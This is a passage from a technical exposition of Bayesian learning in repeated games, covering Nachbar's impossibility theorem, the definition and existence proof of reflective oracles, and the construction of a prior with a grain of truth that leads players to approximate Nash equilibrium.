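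Miller and Sanchirico extend this construction to any two beliefs that keep disagreeing by some fixed amount. Such disagreement therefore produces an event that one observer considers possible and the other does not, which absolute continuity forbids. Ruling out all such events in advance is a much stronger assumption than it looks. With finitely many possibilities, a player only has to give each one positive weight, but an infinitely repeated game has too many possible courses of play for each to receive positive weight. The players could restrict themselves to a countable list, but Miller and Sanchirico ask how they would agree on the same list before the game begins.

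They also object that the condition is rare. A belief about an infinite sequence amounts to a separate forecast after every finite history. If we pick these forecasts at random, separately for two people, there is no reason for them to become more alike. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves this for a broad range of ways to draw priors at random. With probability 1, the two people never come to agree even about the next observation, and each is certain that the sequence lies in a set that the other considers impossible.

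The rarity result is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody forms a prior by picking a forecast at random for every history. People favour simple patterns, and Solomonoff's prior gives them more weight. The result does show that agreement requires a substantive restriction on beliefs, which Bayes' rule cannot supply. Accurate short-run forecasting also does not require absolute continuity. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes many cases in which forecasts of the near future become accurate at almost all times without it. For example, the learner who is unsure of a coin's bias has a uniform prior that gives each exact bias probability zero, yet his forecasts approach the true probability. Relaxing absolute continuity in this way does not avoid Nachbar's theorem, because its learnability condition already requires only that forecasts of the near future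 become accurate at almost all times.

### Learning only what optimal opponents do

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) challenges learnability instead. For play to approach a Nash equilibrium, the players need to predict the play that their own best responses produce, but not what would happen if either player used another strategy from the set.

This matters in coordination games. Suppose both players earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Player 1's evil twin always shows the other side, so both earn nothing. An opponent who optimised and could predict player 1 would not play this way, and player 1 loses nothing by being unable to learn that an opponent is his evil twin. But in matching pennies the evil twin wins every round, and Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius.

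He therefore replaces the pure maxmin payoff with the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action when the opponent plays a best response to it. His own impossibility result requires this payoff to be below the minmax payoff.

| Game (player 1's payoffs) | Pure maxmin | Maxmin against a best-responding opponent | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coordination game | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
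| Chicken | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By this test, chicken and the coordination game escape the conflict, but matching pennies does not. Norman's impossibility result also applies only to fairly impatient players. However, he shows that if all nearly optimal play gives every action positive probability after every history, the conflict persists at any level of patience where Nachbar's result holds. This fits an earlier impossibility result by Foster and Young (2001) about learning mixed equilibria.

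For games that escape this problem, Norman proves that consistency and his weaker form of learnability together lead to approximate equilibrium play. In his example, each player of a coordination game knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds. If κ is large enough and each player starts with a uniform prior over such strategies, there are nearly optimal strategies under which the players eventually coordinate with probability 1. The proof requires that the players know the limit on memory, because otherwise strategies that look alike for a long time could still diverge later.

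This lets Bayesian learning succeed in an important group of games, but only with suitably chosen priors. A player who gives positive weight to every computable strategy will learn to predict an evil twin even if no sensible opponent would act like one. With that prior, Nachbar's argument applies to the coordination game as well as to matching pennies. A class that contains all computable strategies and its own best responses must therefore violate one of his other conditions. The class built from reflective oracles violates purity because it contains randomised best responses but, as Leike and colleagues note, typically lacks deterministic ones.

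## What is a reflective oracle?

Players who simulate each other never finish, so they consult a reflective oracle instead. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed type in a single step, and programs can consult it while they run. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above *p*. That program may consult the same oracle, and may even ask about itself, because a standard construction lets a program obtain its own source code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the reflective oracle in its present form.

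Ordinary oracles cannot do this. A halting oracle determines whether a program stops, but only for programs that have no halting oracle. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers an oracle that reports the output of any program, including programs that consult it, and may answer arbitrarily if the program runs forever. No such oracle can exist, because a program could query it for the program's own output and return the opposite. That program always halts, so the oracle would have to report its output correctly, but both possible answers would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it answers questions about the probability of an output, and some of its answers may be random.

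### The definition

Let T be a program and *x* its input, usually the history so far. Let λ(1|*x*) and λ(0|*x*) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle O. They may sum to less than one, since T may run forever. A query consists of T, *x* and a rational threshold *p* between 0 and 1, and O(T, *x*, *p*) is the probability that the oracle answers yes. In the form that Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses, the oracle is reflective if for every T and *x* there is a cutoff *q* such that

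λ(1|*x*) ≤ *q* ≤ 1 − λ(0|*x*),

O(T, *x*, *p*) = 1 whenever *p* < *q*, and O(T, *x*, *p*) = 0 whenever *p* > *q*.

The oracle may answer yes with any probability when *p* = *q*. Its random answers are independent of one another, even when a program repeats a query. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 might choose his side with one call to the oracle. If repeated queries always gave the same answer, player 2 could make the same call, learn player 1's choice and show the other side.

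For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise outputs 0 always halts, so *q* has to be 0.3. The oracle answers yes at a threshold of 0.2 and no at 0.4. At 0.3 either answer is acceptable, because yes only means that *q* is at least *p* and no only means that *q* is at most *p*.

A program can also do the opposite of what the oracle answers. It queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If 1 − *a* were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never output 1. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is *a* = 1/2, so every reflective oracle answers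 this query yes or no with equal probability. If the threshold in the query is 0.3 instead, the program must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7.

Suppose instead that a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and repeats the answer rather than reversing it, outputting 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. It then outputs 1 with probability *a*, the probability that the oracle says yes, and the values 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers even about a program that always halts.

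They can differ much more on a program that never halts. Such a program outputs 0 and 1 with probability zero each, so *q* can be anything from 0 to 1. An oracle with a cutoff of 0.8 answers yes below 0.8 and no above it, as though the program output 1 four times in five. The range is narrower if the program sometimes halts. The coin-flipping machine from the first section defects with probability 1/4, cooperates with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever. If 1 stands for defection, *q* must lie between 1/4 and 1/2.

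### Completion

The cutoff assigns all of a program's missing probability to outputs, so the completed program outputs 1 with probability *q* and 0 with probability 1 − *q*. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe a simple procedure for doing this. It sets the threshold to 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads, it queries the oracle at the current threshold and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it queries the oracle, raises the threshold to 3/4 after a yes or lowers it to 1/4 after a no, and flips again. Each later move is half as large as the one before, as in a binary search.

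For a cutoff of 0.3, the search runs as follows.

| Round | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Chance of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | 1 | 1/64 |

The answers are the binary digits of 0.3. The chance of outputting 1 within the first six rounds is 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 ≈ 0.297, and this total approaches 0.3 as the rounds continue. The procedure stops with probability 1 and needs two queries on average.

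The procedure works even when a threshold equals the cutoff and the oracle's answer is random. Suppose *q* is 1/2 and the oracle answers yes at 1/2 with probability *a*. The procedure outputs 1 in the first round with probability *a*/2. If the coin lands tails, a yes sends the search above 1/2, where every later answer is no and the output is 0. A no sends it below 1/2, where every later answer is yes and the output is 1. The second case has probability (1 − *a*)/2, so the total probability of outputting 1 is 1/2 for every *a*.

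Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search uses only the description of T and never runs it, so it works even if T would loop. Ten queries determine *q* to within about 0.001, and further queries can determine it to any desired precision. It is harder to tell whether a threshold equals *q* exactly. If the oracle answers both yes and no at the same threshold, then that threshold equals *q*. But the oracle may also give the same answer every time at *q*, in which case repeating the query can't confirm that the two are equal.

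Completion also works for whole histories. An earlier version, *multibit* oracles, answered questions about entire strings of output, but the post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes a simpler version, where a program takes the history as input and outputs only the next symbol. Multiplying the completed probabilities along a history gives a proper probability distribution. This distribution gives every history at least as much probability as the original program did, because *q* is at least λ(1|*x*) and 1 − *q* is at least λ(0|*x*). If the program always halts, the completed probabilities are the same as the original ones.

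### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on what programs do, which in turn depends on the oracle's answers. When there is only one query to settle, a consistent answer can be found as follows. Suppose the program always halts within a fixed number of oracle calls, and let *g*(*a*) be the probability that it outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes with probability *a*. Then *g* is a polynomial, so it is continuous. If *g*(0) ≤ *p*, the oracle can always answer no. If *g*(1) ≥ *p*, it can always answer yes. Otherwise *g*(0) > *p* > *g*(1), so *g*(*a*) = *p* for some *a* between 0 and 1. The definition allows any answer when the probability is exactly *p*, so the oracle can answer yes with probability *a*. For example, if the program reverses the oracle's answer and *p* = 1/2, then *g*(*a*) = 1 − *a*, which equals *p* at *a* = 1/2.

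A full oracle must answer infinitely many queries at once, many of them about programs that make further queries. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point argument. Each candidate in their proof consists of two lists, one giving an answer probability *a*(M, *p*) for every program M and threshold *p*, and the other giving an output probability *e*(M), the supposed chance that M outputs 1. A "program" here includes the contents of its memory, so each stage of a computation counts as a program.

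Next, we revise a candidate so that each list agrees with the old candidate. The revised answer to (M, *p*) is yes if *e*(M) > *p*, no if *e*(M) < *p*, and yes with any probability if the two are equal. The revised output probability of M depends on what M does next.

| Next step of M | Revised output probability |
|---|---|
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with anything else | Any number from 0 to 1 |
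| Computes, reaching state N | *e*(N) |
| Flips a coin, reaching N with probability *r*, otherwise N′ | *r* · *e*(N) + (1 − *r*) · *e*(N′) |
| Queries (M′, *p*′), reaching N after yes, N′ after no | *a*(M′, *p*′) · *e*(N) + (1 − *a*(M′, *p*′)) · *e*(N′) |

A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own revisions. Any fixed point gives a reflective oracle, because applying the rules to M for *t* steps makes *e*(M) an average in which runs that have output 1 count as 1, runs that have output 0 count as 0, and runs still in progress count as a value between 0 and 1. So *e*(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within *t* steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within *t* steps. As *t* grows, these approach the two bounds on *q*, so *e*(M) can serve as the cutoff. If M loops forever, the rules only pass the same number from one state to the next, so that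 number can be anything from 0 to 1.

Repeated revision may never reach a fixed point. This happens with the program that reverses the oracle's answer if the starting candidate is one in which the oracle always answers no and the program always outputs 1. The first revision changes the answer to yes, the second changes the output to 0, the third changes the answer back to no, and the fourth changes the output back to 1. The candidate in which both probabilities are 1/2 is a fixed point, but the process repeats these four steps forever and never reaches it.

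The proof therefore uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem guarantees a fixed point if the candidates and their revisions meet three conditions.

- The set of candidates is convex and compact. Convexity means that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate, which is true because every entry is a number between 0 and 1. Compactness means here that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence in which each entry converges to a limit, and that these limits form a candidate.
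- Every candidate has at least one revision, and its revisions form a closed, convex set. Each revised entry is either a definite number or free to take any value from 0 to 1, so averages and limits of revisions are also revisions. Randomisation is essential here. An oracle that could only answer a definite yes or no would have the values 0 and 1 available in a borderline case, but not their average.
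- The revision map has a closed graph. If a sequence of candidates converges to a limit, and a revision of each converges too, then the limit of the revisions is a revision of the limiting candidate. Suppose *e*(M) is above *p* in the limiting candidate. It must be above *p* in all candidates from some point on, so their revised answers are all yes, and so is the limit. If *e*(M) equals *p* in the limit, any answer is allowed. This would fail if the definition required a no at equality, because output probabilities could fall towards *p* while the revised answers stayed at yes.

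Kakutani's theorem is also a standard tool for proving that games have Nash equilibria. For a finite list of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary existence proof by turning the list into a game, provided that the programs query only items on the list and make at most B calls each. Each query has a player who chooses yes or no. If she chooses no, her payoff is *p*; if she chooses yes, it is the probability that the program outputs 1. In equilibrium, she therefore chooses as a reflective oracle must. The program's behaviour depends on her answer, but her choice must not affect the payoffs she is comparing, so other players copy her strategy and supply the answers that the program receives. A variant of matching pennies ensures that they copy it exactly. A list of *n* queries needs *n*(2B + 1) players, which comes to three for the program that reverses the oracle's answer.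 Conversely, programs that use a reflective oracle to choose the better action in a one-shot game play a Nash equilibrium.

The general proof also shows that, for any set of queries, some oracle meets the conditions on that set and gives prescribed answers to all other queries. Wyeth and colleagues apply this to a program that never halts. For any probability distribution over infinite sequences, however hard to compute, they prescribe cutoffs for the program that match the distribution's forecasts after every history. These answers satisfy the definition because the program produces no output that could contradict them, so some reflective oracle gives them. Every distribution is therefore the completion of some program under some reflective oracle. No single oracle covers all distributions, because there are only countably many programs.

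None of this shows how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues later constructed one that is limit-computable and showed that reflective oracles cannot be used as halting oracles.

### How the definition developed

The idea first appeared in a logical form in the forum post *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014). The post proposed a function that takes two mutually exclusive statements about a world, which may mention the function itself. It returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and any value in between if neither is. The existence proof already used Kakutani's theorem. In a comment, Christiano recommended a version with Turing machines, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor that April. His oracle would return a number close to the interval between λ(1) and 1 − λ(0), instead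 of a yes or no.

The early machine versions had trouble with programs that might not halt. According to *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), one of them answered 0 about any program that did not halt under every possible oracle, which made it harder to define a version of Solomonoff's prior. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) dropped the halting requirement and let the oracle fill in the missing probability. This made it easy to define a universal prior by picking a program at random, with shorter ones more likely, running it, and letting the oracle complete the result. The main definition in the paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano covers only programs that halt with probability 1, but its appendix extends the existence proof to all programs.

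Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires a yes when λ(1|*x*) > *p* and a no when λ(0|*x*) > 1 − *p*, but allows any answer in between and does not require a common cutoff. An oracle could then answer every query about a program that never halts by flipping a fair coin. The binary search would end at a random point, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so they define the completed probability as the expected endpoint, here 1/2. The looser conditions slightly simplify their construction of a limit-computable oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with a definite cutoff a "step" reflective oracle and trace the stricter definition to Fallenstein and colleagues. The conditions printed in the 2015 appendix are the looser ones, but the oracle constructed in its proof has a cutoff.

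The looser definition covers only two output symbols, but players often have more than two actions. With more symbols, the oracle needs a separate cutoff for each. The two-symbol conditions would allow a program that never halts to have a cutoff of 0.9 for each of three actions, but these cannot be the probabilities of a single choice. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require that each cutoff be at least the program's own probability for that symbol and that the cutoffs sum to 1. Their existence proof replaces each output probability with a full distribution over the symbols. The set of such distributions is also convex and compact, so the rest of the proof changes little.

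Wyeth and colleagues also give symbols types, because a player's program should output an action while the program for the game should output observations and rewards. They use a single oracle rather than one for each type, because programs of one type need to query the oracle about programs of another. The cutoffs must sum to 1 within each type. The type of the symbol in a query shows which kind of output the program should produce. If a player's program outputs an observation when it should output an action, the oracle treats this like a failure to halt and reassigns the probability to the available actions.

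## How do reflective oracles solve the problem?

The solution fixes one reflective oracle that every player can consult. The class of strategies consists of all those that programs can carry out with the oracle's help. To have a grain of truth, this class needs a prior that covers all its strategies, and it must contain best responses to that prior. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class meets both requirements, building on the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues.

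### A list of all the strategies

Programs are finite texts, so an algorithm can list all probabilistic Turing machines with access to the oracle as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Many of them don't define a strategy on their own, because they loop forever after some histories or output something that is not an action. No algorithm can tell which programs fail in these ways, but they can all stay on the list because completion turns every program into a strategy. The class consists of the strategies π_T obtained by completing each program T on the list.

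The completed strategies are exactly the reflective-oracle-computable ones, meaning those that some program with access to the oracle can carry out. If a program already gives a proper probability to every action, completion leaves it unchanged, so its strategy is among the completed ones. Conversely, a program can carry out any completed strategy by using the oracle for a binary search. Whichever reflective oracle the players share, the class contains every ordinary computable strategy, because the oracle has nothing to fill in when a program always answers.

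The binary search never runs T, so a player can also use it to calculate another player's action probabilities to any desired precision without starting an endless chain of simulations.

### A prior inside the class

Suppose each program T has a positive prior weight *w*(T), the weights sum to 1, and a program can calculate them to any precision. Then the ordinary mixture is itself in the class, because its forecast for the next action is a ratio of two numbers that a program can calculate with the oracle's help.

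The simplicity-based weights of Solomonoff and AIXI are less convenient. They have the form 2^(−K(T)), where K(T) is the length of the shortest description of T. A program can search for short descriptions and raise its estimate of the weight whenever it finds a better one, but it never learns that the search is over. Such weights are only lower semicomputable, and they add up to less than 1. (If they added up to 1, the difficulty would disappear. As soon as the estimates reached a total of 0.99, none of them could be more than 0.01 too low.)

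A program can sample an action from probabilities that it can only approximate from below. It assigns each action a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, with length equal to the current estimate of that action's probability. When an estimate rises, the program assigns that action another segment to cover the increase. Meanwhile, it draws a random point in the interval digit by digit, and outputs an action once the digits drawn so far guarantee that the point lies in one of that action's segments. This method fails if an estimate can fall, because the program may already have output an action based on a segment that it would then have to take back.

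A mixture's forecasts can fall in this way. Its forecast for heads after a history *x* is its probability for *x* followed by heads, divided by its probability for *x*. If the current estimates of these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the forecast is 0.5. If the estimate for *x* later rises to 0.5 while the other stays the same, the forecast drops to 0.4. Wyeth and colleagues therefore do not know whether any program samples from the mixture, and without such a program the oracle has nothing to complete.

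An earlier method has the same problem. Fallenstein and colleagues' 2015 paper on Solomonoff induction and AIXI used rejection sampling, which draws a hypothesis according to the weights, accepts it with the probability that it gave to the history so far, and draws again after a rejection. A later comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this only works if the weights can be calculated to any precision. Suppose that the weights add up to 0.8, so that each draw has a 20 per cent chance of never finishing. If every hypothesis gave the history a probability of 1/1024, the procedure would produce an action only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The oracle would choose the action the other 99.6 per cent of the time, and its choices would not have to reflect the evidence.

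The remedy is to change the denominator. Let π_T(*x*) be the probability that π_T gives to a player's actions in the history *x*, given what he observed. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program Q that obtains its own source code and, after the history *x*, outputs the action *a* with probability

Σ *w*(T) π_T(*xa*) / π_Q(*x*).

The denominator is now the probability that Q itself, after completion, gives to the history. A binary search can find this probability to any precision, so only the numerator has to be approximated from below, and the estimated ratio can only rise. The definition isn't circular, because the forecast for each round uses only Q's completed forecasts for earlier rounds. The oracle then completes Q into a strategy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues call this strategy ζ.

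Suppose, for example, that there are only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 0.5 and a fair coin with weight 0.3, so 0.2 of the weight is missing. The last column shows one way the oracle might complete the program.

| | Q outputs heads | Q outputs tails | Missing | Heads, tails after completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Round 2, after heads | 0.575/0.75 ≈ 0.77 | 0.075/0.75 = 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.80, 0.20 |

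After completion, two heads in a row have probability 0.75 · 0.80 = 0.6. This is more than the weighted sum of 0.575, and more than the 0.5 that dominance over "always heads" requires. The same thing happens in general. Completion never lowers a probability, so

ζ(*xa*) ≥ ζ(*x*) · Σ *w*(T) π_T(*xa*) / ζ(*x*) = Σ *w*(T) π_T(*xa*).

The two factors ζ(*x*) cancel. The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so it dominates every strategy in it, with that strategy's weight as the constant, and therefore ζ does too. ζ differs slightly from the Bayesian mixture. In the example, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would give a forecast of 0.575/0.65, or about 0.88, for the second heads, while ζ gives 0.80. But the merging theorem and the logarithmic bound on prediction errors require only dominance, so a player can use ζ as a prior.

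### Choosing between actions of equal value

A player also needs a best response to his belief. If a program with access to the oracle can calculate the probabilities of his environment to any precision, it can work out the best plan for the next *m* rounds. With geometric discounting, later rounds contribute at most γᵐ to the value, which is less than 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and *m* = 44. The program can therefore estimate the value of each action to any precision.

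Accurate estimates of each action's value do not always settle which action to choose. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, estimates with errors below 0.05 are enough to choose heads. But if both are worth exactly 0.5, no precision is enough, and a program that waits for a clear winner never acts. The program could instead stop at a fixed precision, but then it would sometimes pick the slightly worse action, so it would achieve only an ε-best response.

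Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around ties when they introduced reflective oracles for one-shot games. They construct a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1) / 2,

where V is the value of an action. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then shows heads after a yes and tails after a no.

| V(heads) | V(tails) | Probability of output 1 | Oracle's answer | Choice |
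|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Yes | Heads |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | No | Tails |
| 0.500002 | 0.5 | 0.500001 | Yes | Heads |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes or no, perhaps at random | Either |

No program that works with a fixed precision can handle the case in the third row. In the last row, the oracle's answer can be arbitrary, but both choices are optimal there.

The comparison program does not need exact values either. It draws a random number digit by digit, compares it with better and better estimates of the required probability, and outputs 1 or 0 once it is clear which is larger. The random number equals the required probability with probability zero, so the program almost surely halts, even when the two actions tie. With more than two actions, the player compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on.

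Leike and colleagues extended this method from one-shot games to infinite ones, proving a result that the 2015 paper on AIXI had stated without proof. The strategy randomises only when actions tie. The class typically lacks deterministic best responses, because a rule such as "show heads whenever the two sides are equally good" requires the player to recognise a tie, which he cannot do reliably with the oracle.

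### Both conditions together

Suppose that three players know the game, and that player 1 believes each of his opponents independently plays ζ. Player 2 actually plays another strategy from the class, which has weight 1/100 in ζ, and player 3 plays one with weight 1/1000. Then ζ gives player 2's actions at least 1/100 of their true probability, and player 3's at least 1/1000. Player 1's belief therefore gives every history at least 1/100,000 of its true probability, so the true distribution over histories is absolutely continuous with respect to his belief.

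His belief combines the rules of the game with two copies of ζ. A program can calculate all of these with the oracle's help, so the comparison method gives him a best response that belongs to the class. This establishes the grain of truth property. The argument works for any computable game, repeated or not, and for all positive, lower semicomputable weights. The players can use different weights.

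The best response to ζ is a program that sets up a comparison and submits it to the oracle. That program was on the list from the start, so ζ already gives it positive weight. In Nachbar's example with three strategies, the best response fell outside the class because each new strategy changed somebody's beliefs and so created a new best response. The mutual dependence remains with reflective oracles, but it is now in the oracle's answers, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent for all programs at once.

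### Players who know each other's programs

The same tools give an equilibrium theorem for players who have no uncertainty about one another. For any computable game, the class contains strategies that are best responses to each other. This looks circular at first, since each player's best strategy depends on the other's.

The comparison method amounts to an algorithm that takes the source code of the game and of all the players' programs and outputs a best-response program for any one player. The theorem requires a set of programs, one per player, in which each behaves exactly like the program the algorithm outputs for that player when given the same set as input. Such a set exists by Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own source code as data. Each player's program can reconstruct the whole set, apply the algorithm to it and run the result.

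Player 1's program gets the probabilities of player 2's actions from the oracle, makes its comparison and halts. Leike stresses that the programs halt even though their definition is infinitely recursive. Because they halt, completion does not alter them, and each player responds to what the others actually do.

Matching pennies shows how this leads to a fair coin toss. In a single round, player 1 shows heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Player 1 wants the sides to match, so heads is worth *q* to him and tails 1 − *q*, and his comparison program outputs 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2 = *q*. Player 2 wants the sides to differ, and her program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *p*. If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would have to make player 1 show heads, so *p* would be 1. Player 2's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so she would show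 tails and *q* would be 0, a contradiction. Any *q* below 1/2 fails in the same way, and so does any *p* other than 1/2. Both players therefore show heads half the time, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response after every history, even one that never occurs in equilibrium play. This holds because each program makes a new comparison after whatever history it receives. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is weaker in this respect, since it covers only actual play, but their players have to learn each other's strategies, while these players already know them. The purpose of ζ is to represent players who start without this knowledge.

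### The escape from Nachbar's theorem

The class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating only one of his four conditions, purity. It satisfies learnability because ζ dominates every strategy in it. The caution and symmetry condition holds because relabelling a program's actions gives another program on the list, and consistency holds because the class contains exact best responses. Purity requires each randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability. Some randomising strategies in this class have no such counterpart.

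Leike's thesis contains such a strategy. In round *t*, it queries the oracle on whether the *t*-th program on the list would show heads with probability above 1/2, given the history so far. It shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Suppose T₁ always shows heads, T₂ alternates starting with heads, and T₃ tosses a fair coin. The strategy shows tails in round 1 and heads in round 2. In round 3 the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer either way and the strategy's choice may be random.

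Every deterministic strategy in the class has some place *s* on the list, and in round *s* it takes an action that the contradicting strategy never takes at that point. So no deterministic strategy can be the counterpart that purity requires. The contradicting strategy is also on the list, but it does not refute itself, because it is not deterministic. In the round matching its own place, it behaves like the program that reverses the oracle's answer about itself, showing heads with probability 1/2.

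Purity holds for ordinary computable strategies because a deterministic program can estimate the probabilities in a randomised strategy and always take an action with a high estimate. With the oracle, the calculation may involve random answers, so the same program can choose different actions on two runs with the same history. Nachbar's argument that players should also consider the simpler, deterministic version of a strategy loses its force here, because the class may contain no program that implements that version.

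Suppose player 2 is the evil twin, who always does the opposite of what player 1 does, and player 1 cares only about the current round of matching pennies. Player 2 asks the oracle for the same comparison as player 1, then shows the opposite side. If the oracle always answered "heads", he would show heads and she would show tails. But her strategy is in the class, so he eventually learns to predict her. Once he expects tails, tails is his better choice, so the oracle can no longer answer "heads". A constant answer of "tails" fails for the same reason.

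The oracle must therefore randomise, which the definition allows only if he considers the two sides exactly equal. The oracle can make them equal because his forecast depends on its answers. The more often it answers "heads", the more he expects his twin to show tails, and some intermediate frequency makes his forecast exactly 1/2. The oracle answers her query and his independently, so she cannot reliably do the opposite of what he does, and he wins about half the rounds.

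### What the 2016 paper left unproved

Leike and colleagues announced a full solution in 2016. Their class consists of environments, not strategies. They list all programs that produce observations and rewards, complete them with the oracle, and form a mixture over the results. They prove that the completed mixture belongs to the class and that a program with the oracle can carry out a best response to it. A computable game played by several such Bayesian players is therefore one of the environments that each player considers possible. The 2016 work also contains the existence theorem for subgame perfect equilibria and a convergence theorem for players who use Thompson sampling.

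Leike and colleagues said only that convergence for Bayesian players in repeated games, Kalai and Lehrer's original question, follows "immediately". Wyeth and colleagues disagree, writing that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution entirely correctly because it neither constructed the required class of strategies nor showed that the theorem's conditions hold. Their criticism carries some weight because Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

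Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and hold a separate, independent belief about each opponent's strategy. A mixture over all environments, by contrast, also includes different games, such as one where a single wrong move brings zero reward forever. A player with such a mixture can have a grain of truth and still never learn to play well, as the 2016 paper shows.

The later paper supplies the missing steps by defining the class of strategies, constructing ζ within it, and using both to verify Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. It also drops Leike and colleagues' mistaken requirement that every player know that the others are Bayesian. Players don't need this knowledge if their prior covers the whole class.

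Wyeth and colleagues also make more technical changes. They extend the oracle to more than two symbols, and they distinguish sampling from a distribution using the oracle from approaching its probabilities from below, which the earlier paper had conflated. Even if one program can sample from a distribution using the oracle, it isn't obvious that another can approach the probabilities from below, because the oracle's answers are random.

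The gap was more in the formulation than in the ideas. The 2016 proof already divides by the mixture's own completed probability, which is the technique behind Q, and uses the oracle to compare actions. According to the comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, the 2016 construction handles lower semicomputable weights once it is properly formalised.

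## Do Bayesian players reach equilibrium in a known game?

If all players know a computable repeated game and start from the prior ζ, they eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player believes every opponent independently plays ζ, and that each player best responds to this belief with a strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. They prove that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, future play from some round on always stays within ε of the play in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

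The proof consists of checking that these players meet the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer.

| Condition | How the players meet it |
|---|---|
| The game repeats, and everyone sees all actions | A player's observation in each round is the list of the others' actions |
| Each player knows his own payoffs | His payoffs are a computable function of the actions in the current round |
| He treats his opponents as independent | His belief multiplies separate copies of ζ, one for each opponent |
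| He best-responds to his belief | The oracle compares his actions and settles ties |
| Actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to his belief | Every opponent's best response is in the class, and ζ dominates the class |

The prior ζ is fixed before anyone computes a best response, and a player's environment contains the others' strategies but not his own, so there is no circularity between the last two rows.

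The theorem covers only best responses that belong to the class. If a player always shows heads when heads and tails have the same expected payoff, his strategy may lie outside the class, and the others are then not guaranteed to learn to predict him.

### What the players need to know

Wyeth and colleagues point out that players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although Leike and colleagues required this knowledge in 2016. The prior ζ covers every strategy in the class, sensible or not.

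If player 2 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, player 1 learns to predict her without assuming that she is rational. The two do not reach an equilibrium, but only because she could play better. All players must therefore best-respond for play to approach equilibrium, but they do not need to know that the others do. Player 1 also does not need to know player 2's payoffs, since they would help him only if he assumed that she was trying to maximise them.

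### Even odds in matching pennies

In repeated matching pennies, the theorem implies that each player's probability of showing heads approaches 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues draw this conclusion only for players who care little about future rounds (a discount factor close to 0). The restriction is unnecessary because, according to the survey article *Belief Learning*, repeated matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players randomise evenly in every round.

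To see why patience makes no difference, suppose both players use the discount factor γ. One of them wins each round, so their values add up to 1. Each can secure 1/2 by always tossing a fair coin, so in equilibrium each gets exactly 1/2, and this remains true of the rest of the game after any history that can occur. Now suppose that after such a history player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + *d*, where *d* is positive. Player 2 can show tails in that round and toss fair coins from then on, which is worth

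(1 − γ)(1/2 + *d*) + γ/2 = 1/2 + (1 − γ)*d*.

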